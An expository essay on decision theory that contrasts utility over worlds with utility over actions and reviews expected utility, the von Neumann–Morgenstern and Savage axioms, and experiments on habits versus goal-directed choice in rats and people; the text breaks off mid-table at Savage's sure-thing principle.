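# Utility over Worlds and Utility over Actions

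## Worlds, actions, observations and utility

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and wants bear on its choices, where an agent is anything that chooses among options. A theorist can describe an agent in two ways. The first is only to rank its possible actions from best to worst. The second is to assign a number to each way the whole world might turn out, then calculate the ranking of actions from those numbers and the agent's beliefs about what would follow from each action.

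The classical theory derives an agent's ranking of actions from the value it assigns to outcomes and its beliefs about which actions lead to them. For example, someone may swallow a bitter medicine because they value health and believe the medicine will bring it, while attaching no value to swallowing it. Since the ranking alone would be enough to determine what to do, we need a reason to include values and beliefs in the description, and we must first define these terms exactly.

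### Worlds, propositions and beliefs

A possible world is a complete way things could be. It includes the facts the agent knows nothing about, what the agent does, what the agent sees, and everything that follows. Exactly one possible world is the actual one, and the agent does not know which. A proposition, or event, is a set of possible worlds, and it is true if the actual world is among them. For example, the proposition that the patient has an infection is the set of all worlds in which she has one.

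Nobody can write down a complete world, so in practice people group worlds together and describe only the differences that matter. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how this can go wrong, using the example of two arrested partners who each choose between confessing and staying silent. If a table of the possible results lists only one's own years in prison, confessing comes out better whatever the partner does. But a prisoner who wants to minimize their combined sentence needs a table that lists both sentences, and on that table silence comes out better whatever the partner does. The description of a result therefore has to include everything that matters to the agent. A complete world omits nothing, so making each result a complete world, an option that Schwarz elsewhere calls natural, meets this requirement automatically.

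A probability measure P represents the agent's beliefs. When there are finitely many worlds, P assigns each one a probability from 0 to 1, these probabilities add up to 1, and the probability of a proposition is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in it. Probabilities here are degrees of confidence, so the agent can be uncertain even about matters that are already settled, such as whether an infection is present.

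A utility function U gives each world w a number U(w) for how good the agent takes that world to be. Utility here covers whatever moves the agent, including duty, cravings and concern for other people, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains. The word can mislead because Bentham and Mill tied it to pleasure. A mother who knowingly accepts hardship for her children's sake may have a utility function that gives high numbers to worlds in which the children do well, so she need not be miscalculating her own welfare.

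*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) argues against a version of the classical picture in which utility is a function of worlds and worlds are physical configurations of the universe. Demski points out that if utility is a function of worlds, knowing every fact about a world leaves no uncertainty about its utility. And if the agent cares about beauty but a world is a list of particle positions, the utility function itself has to identify beauty from those positions.

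### The value of an action

An action is something the agent can choose to do. Belief connects actions to worlds: for each action a, the agent has a probability distribution over worlds, written P(w | a), "the probability of w given a". The value of the action is then

V(a) = Σ P(w | a) · U(w),

where the sum runs over all worlds w. This is the action's expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible worlds, weighted by their probabilities. The three functions have different inputs and outputs. U takes a world and returns a number. P(· | ·) takes an action and returns a distribution over worlds. V takes an action and returns a number, and it comes last, because it needs the other two. (Decision theorists disagree over whether P(w | a) should express what the action is evidence for or what it would cause, but the two readings agree in ordinary cases like the next one.)

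Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who has an infection with probability 0.2. A drug cures the infection with probability 0.9 and always has side effects. The patient is well without an infection and ill with an uncured one. The doctor assigns a utility of 100 to the patient being well and 0 to her being ill, and subtracts 10 for side effects. The worlds then fall into five groups.

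| Action | Infection | Result | Probability given the action | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | absent | well, with side effects | 0.80 | 90 |
| Treat | present, cured | well, with side effects | 0.18 | 90 |
| Treat | present, not cured | ill, with side effects | 0.02 | −10 |
| Do not treat | absent | well | 0.80 | 100 |
| Do not treat | present | ill | 0.20 | 0 |

Treating has the value 0.80 × 90 + 0.18 × 90 + 0.02 × (−10) = 88. Not treating has the value 0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 0 = 80, so the doctor should treat.

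The doctor did not have to like prescribing drugs for treating to receive the higher number, because her preferences entered only through the last column. She could never see a result of 88. A treated patient ends in a world worth either 90 or −10, and the expected utility of 88 is the average of these values weighted by probability. Four times out of five, the patient will turn out to have suffered side effects for nothing. This does not make the decision a mistake, because the doctor had to choose based on what she believed, without knowing the patient's true condition.

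An act can also be the worse choice even if its most likely outcome is good. In a second case from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone is 80 per cent confident that a mushroom is edible and 20 per cent confident that it is deadly. A good meal has a utility of 1, staying hungry −1 and death −100. Eating the mushroom will probably end well, but its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, while that of leaving it alone is −1.

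So far the doctor acts without observing anything. An observation is what an agent perceives before it acts, such as the result of a blood test. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. With two possible test results and two actions, there are four policies: treat in either case, treat in neither, treat only after a positive result, or treat only after a negative one. A policy's expected utility is defined like an action's, with P(w | policy) in place of P(w | a). When there is nothing to observe, choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action.

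### Ends and means

The patient's health is an end, and giving her the drug is a means to it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, argues that ordinary language blurs this distinction because people say "I want" about both. In his example, a man's sister has pneumonia, and he wants to give her penicillin and to save her life. Giving her penicillin is an instrumental value, which he wants because of what he expects it to lead to. Saving her life is a terminal value, which he wants for its own sake.

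As stated, the definition can make a true end look like a means. If saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, her brother would withhold the penicillin, though with grief. His wish that she live would then seem to depend on its consequences too. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by replacing the English definition with a small formal system of the kind just described. Outcomes have utilities, here 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. Actions have probabilities of outcomes. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't, so the expected utilities of the two actions are 0.9 and 0.3. An outcome in this system does not lead to further outcomes, so "she recovers and the Earth is destroyed" is a single outcome with its own utility. The black hole therefore no longer raises doubt about whether her survival was a true end. Assigning utilities to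 complete worlds also solves the problem, because the black hole is already part of the world being evaluated.

Utility and expected utility are different quantities, since utility applies to outcomes and expected utility to actions. Both are real numbers, but Yudkowsky points out that so are wind speed and temperature. He uses the distinction against a familiar argument that everyone is selfish. A philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son only wants the pleasant belief that he is doing well. Someone objects that mothers have died pushing their sons out of the path of a truck. The philosopher answers that such a mother must still have valued that choice above the others, but he has switched from outcomes to actions. A maximiser of expected utility picks the action with the highest expected utility whatever it wants, so the mother's ranking of that action first doesn't show which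 outcomes she wanted. This defeats the philosopher's reply but doesn't refute the claim that people care only about their own states of mind. A defender can still say that the mother was mistaken about what would make her better off, though that is a factual claim about people and needs its own evidence.

The formula gives utilities to worlds and expected utilities to actions, with no separate term for means. Means become useful in the calculation when the agent's beliefs have causal structure. If clearing an infection leads to health however the doctor clears it, the doctor can save effort by first asking what would clear the infection and then how to bring that about. Clearing the infection is now an intermediate goal, a shortcut that fails where the regularity behind it fails. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who needs to get into a car to drive to a shop does not tear off the door with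 a steam shovel, even though that would get them into the car.

Adding up the values of means is a further error. *terminal vs instrumental*, a LessWrong reference entry, warns that such a sum may count the same value several times. If the doctor gave 100 points for prescribing the drug, 100 for clearing the infection and 100 for the patient's health, a single recovery would score 300. One thing can still be both an end and a means. *Intrinsic values*, a University of Hong Kong teaching page, gives the example of someone who wants a dog both for its own sake and for company. The classical picture treats these roles separately. Owning the dog as an end raises the utility of the worlds that contain it, while getting the dog as a means raises the probability of worlds with company in them.

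The value of a means changes with beliefs about its effects. Let q be the probability that the drug cures an infection. The value of treating is then 70 + 20q, which is 88 when q is 0.9 and 80, the same as not treating, when q is 0.5. Suppose two colleagues both oppose treatment. One thinks that the drug works in only 40 per cent of infections. The other accepts the 90 per cent figure but thinks that the side effects are twice as bad, a loss of 20. Both assign the same action values, 78 for treating and 80 for not treating. But a good clinical trial could change the first colleague's mind and would not change the mind of the second, who already accepts that the drug usually works.

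### Utility over observations and utility over actions

Nothing so far limits what a utility function can depend on. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay that draws a sharp boundary between an agent and its environment, sorts agents by whether they assign utility to states of the environment, their own internal states, their observations or their actions. A machine that wants the universe to contain many paperclips has utility over the environment. One that cares only about being happy has utility over internal states. One that wants to surround itself with a perfect virtual reality has utility over observations, and "twitch-bot", which has no sensors and cares only about twitching, has utility over actions. An agent can also combine these, like a person who wants the best results for everyone but refuses to get them in certain ways.

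All four are special cases of utility over worlds, because a possible world includes what the agent sees, feels and does. In each case, U depends on only a small part of the world. An agent has utility over observations if U(w) depends only on what the agent observes in w, so any two worlds that look the same to the agent have the same utility.

A famous thought experiment tests whether a person could be satisfied with a utility function over observations. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a brain to produce any experience its owner desires. A customer would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to the head. Nozick asks whether one should plug in for life. Utility over observations must give the same number to a world in which someone writes the novel and a world in which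 the machine gives that person exactly the same experiences. It therefore can't represent the preference of anyone who would rather have written the book, which utility over worlds represents by giving the first world a higher number.

Nozick expected people to refuse the machine and concluded that something besides experience matters to them. Refusal alone is weaker evidence for this than it seems, since people might also decline because they distrust the equipment or are attached to the lives they already have. But the argument about the structure of utility requires only that someone could coherently prefer the real novel, and that preference is easy to understand. Similar preferences are common in ordinary life. A doctor who wants her patient to be well does not want a chart that falsely reports a recovery instead, even if she would never find out. Demski counts the freedom to care about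 things beyond one's observations among the main commitments of the classical picture. He contrasts it with standard reinforcement learning, the training of artificial agents by reward, where preferences are limited to what the agent observes.

Utility over actions is the opposite extreme. Suppose U(w) depends only on which action the agent performs in w, so that U(w) = g(a) for every world in which it does a. Then V(a) = Σ P(w | a) · g(a) = g(a), because the probabilities add up to 1. The agent's beliefs about consequences therefore have no effect on V(a). Twitch-bot would twitch whatever it believed about the effects of twitching. The doctor's 88 and 80 are also numbers assigned to actions, but she calculates them using her beliefs, so they change when her beliefs change.

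### What the numbers measure

The example assumed the utilities 100, 90, 0 and −10. Ranking the four kinds of result would not have been enough to reach a decision. If the utility of being well with side effects were 50 instead of 90, the ranking would stay the same, but the value of treating would drop to 0.98 × 50 − 0.2 = 48.8, and the doctor should then not treat the patient. Decisions under uncertainty depend on the size of the differences between utilities, so those differences need a meaning.

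The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) recounts how Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used choices between lotteries to give utility numbers meaning. For example, being well might have utility 100 and being ill utility 0. A doctor then chooses for her patient between being well with side effects for certain and a lottery that makes the patient well with probability p and ill otherwise, with no side effects either way. If the doctor is indifferent when p is 0.9, being well with side effects lies nine tenths of the way up the scale, at 90. If she were indifferent when p is 0.5, it would be at 50.

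This procedure assumes that the doctor judges lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that the assumption follows from four conditions on her preferences. Completeness requires that she can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function ranks the lotteries in the same order by expected utility. The agent need not calculate expected utilities for this description to fit its preferences.

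The theorem also leaves the zero and the unit of the utility scale arbitrary. Any other function that represents the same preferences has the form aU + b, with a positive, just as Fahrenheit is a stretched and shifted version of Celsius. The doctor could divide all her utilities by 100 and get 0.88 and 0.80, or add 10 to each and get 98 and 90, and she would choose the same action every time. Ratios of differences stay the same, so the step from "well" down to "well with side effects" is always a tenth of the step from "well" down to "ill". But saying that treating is ten per cent better than not treating is meaningless, because adding 10 to every utility changes that percentage. The theorem also provides no common unit for comparing one person's utilities with another's.

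Independence is the condition that people most visibly violate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, in which a draw from 100 tickets decides the prize. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many of the same people prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34, with nothing on the remaining tickets in each case. If u is the utility of money, the first preference requires 0.34u(2400) to be greater than 0.33u(2500) + 0.01u(0), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function over amounts of money can satisfy both.

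One defence is that describing outcomes only in terms of money leaves out something these people care about. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may be worse than getting nothing when nothing was likely anyway, and a utility function over complete worlds can assign the two outcomes different utilities. The philosophers Baccelli and Mongin object that such redescription is ad hoc. Schwarz replies that every systematic theory needs a way to distinguish outcomes, and that using complete worlds is one principled way to do so. The reply is fair, but the more finely a theory divides outcomes, the fewer patterns of choice it can rule out. If every difference between two situations may count as a difference in outcome, the Allais preferences no longer conflict with independence.

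A lottery also comes with known probabilities, whereas the doctor has to judge for herself that the patient's chance of infection is 0.2. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows how to measure utility once the probabilities are given. In 1954, Leonard Savage gave axioms from which an agent's probabilities and utilities both follow.

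## Why an agent needs beliefs about its actions and not only a ranking of them

Savage's axioms interest only someone who already wants to include beliefs in the description of an agent. The doctor could act today using only a ranking of her two actions. The argument for also giving her beliefs depends on what happens when her circumstances or information change.

### The argument by premises

The argument runs as follows:

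1. The same action has different effects in different circumstances.
2. The agent cares about those effects.
3. Evidence about the circumstances, or about what the action does in them, should therefore be able to change the agent's ranking of its actions.
4. So the agent should calculate the ranking from its beliefs and values instead of storing it.

If the patient has an infection, treating her with the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and not treating her has a utility of 0. If she has no infection, treating her has a utility of 90 and not treating her has a utility of 100. The better action therefore depends on the probability of infection, p. The expected utility is 90 − 10p for treating and 100 − 100p for not treating, and these are equal when p is one ninth. So the doctor should treat the patient if p is 0.2, but not if a blood test lowers it to 0.1.

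Evidence about the drug can also reverse the ranking. Suppose a large trial shows that the drug cures no one. The value of treating then falls from 88 to 70, below the 80 for not treating, although the doctor has changed only one belief and none of her utilities. That belief also affects the value of other actions, such as stocking the drug, recommending it to a colleague, or paying for a blood test whose only use is to decide who gets it. A doctor who had stored a separate rank for each of these actions would have to correct the ranks one at a time, and she couldn't tell from the ranks which ones the trial affects.

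The premise that the agent cares about the effects of its actions is false for some agents. Twitch-bot, for example, needs only a stored ranking of actions. Some people also care about certain acts for their own sake, and the more they do, the less evidence about consequences influences their choices.

Keeping beliefs and values apart also matters when one agent acts for another. *Planning Under Uncertainty*, a textbook chapter on artificial agents, gives the example of a program that gives medical advice. The right procedure depends on the patient's symptoms and on whether she would accept more pain to stay alert, or a lot of discomfort to live a little longer. Two patients with identical symptoms may therefore need different advice. If a programmer stores only a recommended procedure for each set of symptoms, the program already contains someone's answers to those questions, and the patient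 cannot replace them with her own.

Evidence should change the ranking, but it doesn't follow that the agent must have beliefs. A policy can contain an entry for every body of evidence the doctor might receive, including the report of the trial. For any agent that calculates from beliefs and utilities, a large enough stored policy would pick the same action in every case. But with beliefs, the same behaviour can take less space to store and be easier to correct.

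### The cost of storing a ranking

Suppose the doctor has three possible actions, the patient either has the infection or does not, and each of twenty tests is either positive or negative. The results can combine in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways, so a table that ranks the three actions for each combination needs that many entries.

A doctor with beliefs and utilities can do the same job with 47 numbers. One is the probability of infection before any tests. Forty are likelihoods, two for each test: the probability of a positive result if the patient is infected and the probability if the patient is not. The last six are utilities, one for each action in each of the two conditions. When the results come in, the doctor multiplies the initial probability of infection by the likelihoods of those results given infection, does the same for the absence of infection, and rescales the two products to add up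 to 1. She then averages each action's utilities, weighted by these new probabilities, and ranks the actions by their averages. She can produce any of the million rankings this way when she needs it, without having to write them all down.

The saving depends on the tests being conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the patient is infected, the result of one test carries no information about the others. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an open window, which is evidence that there are people on the street because both are more likely in warm weather. If we already know that it is warm, we may learn nothing more about the street from the window. Without an assumption of this kind, the doctor needs a separate likelihood for nearly every combination of results, once for infected patients and once for uninfected ones. That comes to 2 × (2^20 − 1)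 = 2,097,150 numbers, about twice the size of the table she was trying to avoid.

Schwarz considers a robot with beliefs and desires about only 50 logically independent propositions. These generate 2^50 possible worlds, more than a quadrillion, and without further structure the robot has to store a probability and a utility for almost every one. The classical picture therefore saves storage only for an agent that can exploit regularities in its world and in its own values. Even when those regularities hold, the model is no smaller than the rankings if there are very few tests. For n conditionally independent tests, the doctor needs 2n + 7 numbers for the model, against 2^n rankings. Three tests require 13 numbers against 8 rankings, and four require 15 against 16.

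A defender of stored policies can also reply that a policy need not be a table. If the tests are conditionally independent, the doctor can give each positive result a fixed number of points and use the range the total falls in to rank the actions. Each action's expected utility is linear in the probability of infection, so any two actions swap ranks at most once as that probability rises, and three actions need at most three cut-offs. Twenty point values and three cut-offs make 23 numbers, about half the 47 in the full model. This scoring rule gives the same rankings as the full model, and the doctor who uses it needs no opinion about how common infections are or how bad side effects would be.

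So the count rules out the table, but not every stored policy. The scoring rule is hard to correct when something changes. If the trial shows that the drug is useless, the cut-offs that involve the drug have to move, and the 23 numbers aren't enough to work out where. The doctor who kept the full model changes one utility, the value of giving the drug to an infected patient, and recalculates the rankings as before. She can make that change correctly because she knows that treatment had its value because it cured nine patients in ten. If a manufacturer changes one of the tests, she changes two likelihoods. Repairing the scoring rule requires the beliefs and values it came from.

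### New options and unfamiliar cases

A stored ranking also leaves out any action that did not exist when the agent stored it. The doctor's old ranking puts treating above not treating, but she cannot use it to place a new drug that cures only half of infections and has no side effects. With her beliefs and utilities, she can. Among a hundred patients given the new drug, eighty have no infection and stay well, ten are cured, and ten remain ill. The new drug is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, more than the 88 of the old drug, even though it cures far fewer infections. The doctor needs only one new belief to calculate this, because she already has utilities for being well and being ill without side effects.

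The same difference matters to someone who wants to predict the doctor. Demski concedes that utility theory does not strictly rule out any policy, since any pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories. But an observer has to start with some expectations, and naturally favours simple explanations. Demski argues that expecting simple beliefs and utilities leads to different predictions from expecting a simple policy.

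Suppose an observer has watched the doctor give the drug to fifty patients, all of whom had a fever. The simplest policy that fits all fifty cases is "give the drug to anyone with a fever". A simple account of her beliefs and values also fits them, namely that she wants her patients to be well and thinks their fevers come from infections. The next patient has a fever that the doctor knows was caused by heatstroke. An observer who assumed the policy will expect her to prescribe the drug again, while one who assumed the beliefs and values will expect her not to.

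Demski suspects that goals and beliefs predict people's behaviour better than simple policies do when people face unusual situations and have time to think. His evidence is indirect. People describe one another in terms of goals and beliefs as well as habits and norms, and they would have little reason to mention goals and beliefs if habits and norms predicted behaviour well enough. This is suggestive at best, since people may explain behaviour this way for other reasons. But he also thinks that realistic agents are often better described as following simple policies, and that the most useful account combines both kinds of description.

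### Learning what works without knowing why

The most serious rival to calculating action values is to learn them from experience. An agent can keep one number for each action in each kind of situation, raise the number when the action turns out better than the number predicted, and lower it when the action turns out worse. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this number a Q-value. In its simplest form, the rule for updating it is

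new Q = old Q + α × (result − old Q),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how far a single result moves the value. The gap between the result and the old value is the prediction error.

A doctor who had never heard of infections could use this rule. Among treated patients, 98 per cent end up with a utility of 90 and 2 per cent with a utility of −10, so her stored value for treating would settle around 88. Her value for not treating would settle around 80. She would compare these two numbers and treat her patients, the same choice the doctor with beliefs makes. Psychologists and neuroscientists call this kind of learning model-free because the learner has no model of how its actions lead to their results. Model-based learning uses such a model to predict what each action would bring.

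Stored values work well when the agent meets the same situation often, sees the result soon after each choice, and lives in a world that changes slowly, but they work badly after a sudden change. Suppose the drug stops working and α is 0.02. The stored value for treating drifts from 88 towards 70, but on average it takes thirty more treated patients to fall below 80, and about six of those patients will have infections that the drug fails to cure. A larger α would speed this up but also make the value vary more from one patient to the next. A doctor who can read the trial report and connect it to her choice stops using the drug at once.

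The saving in computation is real, however, and valuing it is consistent with the classical picture. An agent can maximise expected utility without calculating it, and Schwarz points out that stopping to calculate is itself an act that takes time and effort. Calculation can at most identify the act that was best anyway, so an agent generally does better by simply taking that act. A musician who tried to work out the expected utility of each possible next note would ruin the performance. Most people brush their teeth in the morning without deliberating, and they reliably get the result they would have chosen if they had deliberated.

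A habit such as toothbrushing can be a good way to maximise expected utility without including the reason it works. Brushing is useful because it keeps teeth healthy, but the habit would continue even if that connection broke. Experimenters can therefore test whether an animal or a person calculates an action's value or relies on a stored one. They can change the value of a result, or its connection with the action, without letting the subject experience what the action now leads to. The action's value should change immediately if the subject calculates it, but stay the same if it is stored.

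### Rats and devalued food

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports this test on hungry rats. The rats learned to press a lever for one type of food and also received another type whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food the rats had earned by pressing, and gave a control group an aversion to the free food. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but neither food arrived.

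The test is informative because the food is withheld at this stage. If a press had produced the food that the rats now disliked, the bad result could have lowered a stored value for pressing in the ordinary way. But no rat had ever pressed the lever and received something disgusting, so a stored value for pressing should have been equally high in both groups. Yet in both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a greater aversion to food in one group does not explain the difference. The natural explanation is that the rats had learned which food the lever produced and combined this with how much they now wanted that food.

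The experimenters changed the rats' utilities but not their beliefs, whereas the drug trial changes only what the doctor believes. An agent that combines beliefs and utilities should respond to either kind of change.

In 1982, Adams compared rats whose lever presses had earned food 100 times with rats whose presses had earned it 500 times. After the food lost its value, the first group pressed less, but the second pressed as much as rats whose food was still good. This is the standard evidence that a rat's action can at first depend on the result it expects and later become a habit that the sight of the lever and cage is enough to trigger.

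Repetition does not always make an action insensitive to the value of its result. In 2010, Kosaki and Dickinson trained rats extensively on two levers that produced different foods, and the rats' lever pressing remained sensitive to a loss in a food's value. Rats given just as much training on a single lever, with the other food arriving for free, lost that sensitivity. Having to choose between actions with different results seems to keep those results relevant to the choice.

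### Two ways of learning in one task

A rat in a devaluation experiment gets only one surprise, at the end of its training. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task for people that separates the two methods repeatedly. Seventeen people each made 201 pairs of choices. In each pair, they first chose between two symbols, A and B. A led to a red screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and B did the reverse. Each screen offered two more options, each with its own chance of winning money. These chances drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

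A win after a rare transition distinguishes a learner who stores only action values from one with a model of the task. Suppose A usually leads to red and B to blue, but this time someone chooses A, lands on blue, and wins. For the first learner, A becomes more attractive because choosing it led to a win. The second learner concludes that the winning option on the blue screen is better than it seemed, and that B is the way to reach it. If the win raises the second learner's expected value for the blue screen by 10 cents, it raises the value of A by 3 cents and the value of B by 7. The first learner should therefore be more likely to choose A again, and the second less likely.

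Daw and colleagues found signs that people use both stored values and a model of the transitions. People were more likely to repeat a choice that had led to a win (p < 10⁻⁸), as expected if they relied on stored values. But the effect of winning also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare (p < 0.00005), which a learner without a model of the transitions could not produce. The researchers fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, and the median weight was 61 per cent for stored values and 39 per cent for the model. People varied a good deal, with the estimated effect of a win positive for 14 of the 17 and the estimated dependence on the transition positive for only 10.

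Daw and colleagues also scanned people's brains during the task. Neuroscientists had associated activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, with the prediction errors of model-free learning. Daw and colleagues found that this activity reflected predictions from both methods, and that the model influenced it more in people whose choices relied more on the model. This is evidence against the view that one part of the brain stores values without using what another part has computed.

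The mixture also appears in later work. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, an October 2025 study of alcohol use disorder, found the same two effects in people's choices and a mean weight of 0.63 for the model. That weight was not significantly related to the severity of the disorder.

The weight people put on stored values is not a measure of how badly they reason. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which planning with a model did not improve accuracy on this task. Someone who relied on stored values would lose no money and would have less thinking to do. This is the situation in which Schwarz's argument supports using a method that takes little computation.

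### The search for habits in people

If people also store action values, enough practice should make them act like the rats with 500 rewarded presses. Tricomi and colleagues reported this result in 2009. The 31 participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

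de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to produce the same effect in five experiments and failed each time. In the first two, people pressed foot pedals to avoid an unpleasant shock or noise, and the experimenters then visibly disconnected one of the electrodes or removed one of the earpieces. The third used pictures of coins, some of which lost their value in an announced stock market crash. The last two repeated the snack experiment as closely as possible, one in New York and one in Amsterdam.

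| Experiment | People | Training compared | Did more training make people less flexible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | No significant effect (p = 0.19) |
| Avoiding noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | No significant effect (p = 0.062) |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | No; Bayes factor of 4.0 against an effect |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | No; Bayes factor of 4.0 against an effect |
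| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | No |

A Bayes factor of 4 against an effect means that the data are four times as likely if extra training makes no difference as if it makes one. People in these experiments generally adjusted well. After the experimenters disconnected one electrode, responses to the signal for that shock fell by 74 per cent on average, while responses to the signal for the shock they could still receive fell by 2 per cent. In New York, the group with three days of training had pressed the keys 8,642 times on average and the other group 1,897 times, yet both groups still favoured the snack they wanted.

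The shock, noise and coin experiments let people choose between two responses, which also keeps rats flexible. But this can't explain the failures with snacks, where only one key was available at a time. Pool and colleagues ran the snack task at several sites, and Gera and colleagues ran it in a brain scanner, as Tricomi had. Both teams also found no effect of extra training. Most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack however long they had trained, and both teams suggested that the task creates habits within a single day.

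Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest more simply that many of these people still wanted the snack. Someone who has eaten enough chocolate for now may be glad to earn some for later. The experimenters had assumed that the snack's utility had fallen further than it had, and so mistook goal-directed behaviour for habit. To avoid this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money and made one of the two results cost money instead of earning it. Among 107 people, three days of training produced no more habitual behaviour than one day, and most people adjusted to the change. Those who kept responding were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the data of Pool and Gera, and found that apparent habits were more common where the snack had lost less of its appeal. These reanalyses were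 not part of their registered plan, but the results fit the failed replications better than the idea that habits reach full strength in a day.

An experiment can also change what an action does without changing the value of its result, which is closer to what happens to the doctor when the drug stops working. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments of this type. In the first, 50 people learned that pressing a key produced coins 60 per cent of the time and that not pressing produced nothing. They practised with one signal four times as much as with another. Then, without warning, not pressing began to produce coins 90 per cent of the time, while pressing still produced them 60 per cent of the time. Pressing fell from about 0.9 to below 0.4 times a second for both signals, and the data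 were seven times as likely if the extra practice made no difference as if it did. The other two experiments found no effect of practice either. These results are evidence against rigid habits, but they don't show whether people were using a model. Coins kept arriving throughout, so people could have adapted by updating stored values from experience.

In at least one experiment, longer training did make people less sensitive to a loss in value. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes the experiment, a game that people played on their phones in daily life. The results also give a reason not to treat the two literatures as one. In an exploratory analysis, people who relied more on model-free learning were more likely to behave in a goal-directed way after the loss in value, the opposite of what one would expect if habits were simply stored action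 values.

People may also have trained responses that they usually overrule. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people fell back on a practised response when they had to answer very quickly, but chose correctly when they had more time. Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026), in *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, tested whether overruling a response impairs performance. Over three days, 33 people learned which of two keys earned 100 points for each of four pictures, and saw two of the pictures 3.5 times as often as the others. When one kind of 100-point reward then became worthless, the better choice was to switch to the other key for 5 points. Compared with their performance during training, people were slower and less accurate at switching for the pictures they had practised more. They knew which reward had lost its value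 and usually acted on that knowledge, but they had to overrule what they had practised.

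## Savage's theory: beliefs and utilities derived from preferences among acts

The experimenters who devalued the rats' food inferred what an animal believed and wanted from what it did. Savage worked out how far this kind of inference can go if an agent's preferences are perfectly consistent. Earlier theorists had assumed either probabilities or utilities in order to derive the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given and derived utilities. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, as Pawitan and Lee (2021) describe in *On rereading Savage*, took the value of money for granted and derived a person's probabilities from the bets they would accept. In 1926, Ramsey proposed axioms that yield both, but he never gave a full proof. Savage gave one in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), starting only from a ranking of acts.

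### States, outcomes and acts

A state describes everything relevant to the decision that the agent is unsure about and cannot influence. Exactly one state is true. An event is a set of states. An outcome, which Savage calls a consequence, is anything that may happen to the agent, including things that happen to people the agent cares about. An act is a function from states to outcomes, so listing an act's outcome in every state describes it completely.

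Savage's own example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and ruins the other five if it isn't. If the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, Savage splits each state in two, according to the answer. Uncertainty about what an act will do thus becomes uncertainty about the state. The doctor can treat her doubts about the drug in the same way:

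| Act | No infection | Infection the drug would cure | Infection the drug would not cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | well, with side effects | well, with side effects | ill, with side effects |
| Do not treat | well | ill | ill |

Savage also treats a plan as a single act, because a plan such as "break the egg into the bowl, and have toast if that ruins the omelette" assigns an outcome to each state. The agent therefore chooses once among plans, and Savage needs no separate theory for sequences of decisions.

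### The seven axioms

Savage's first axiom, P1, requires the ranking of acts to be complete and transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard argument for transitivity. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. If they start with A, they will trade it for B, trade B for C, and then pay a small sum to get A back, so they lose money through trades they wanted to make. Savage's defence is more modest. He says that a circle in his own preferences makes him uncomfortable in the same way as a contradiction in his beliefs, and that he finds it easy to reverse one of the preferences. He concedes that he couldn't refute someone who felt no such discomfort.

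Completeness is harder to defend, because a reasonable person may be unable to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Most decision theorists therefore require only that someone with gaps in their preferences could fill them in without breaking the other rules.

P2 is the sure-thing principle. Suppose someone has to rank four offers for tomorrow:

| Offer | If it rains | If it does not rain |
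|---|---|---|
| A | museum | boat trip |
| B | cinema | boat trip |
| C | museum | day at home |
| D | cinema | day at home |

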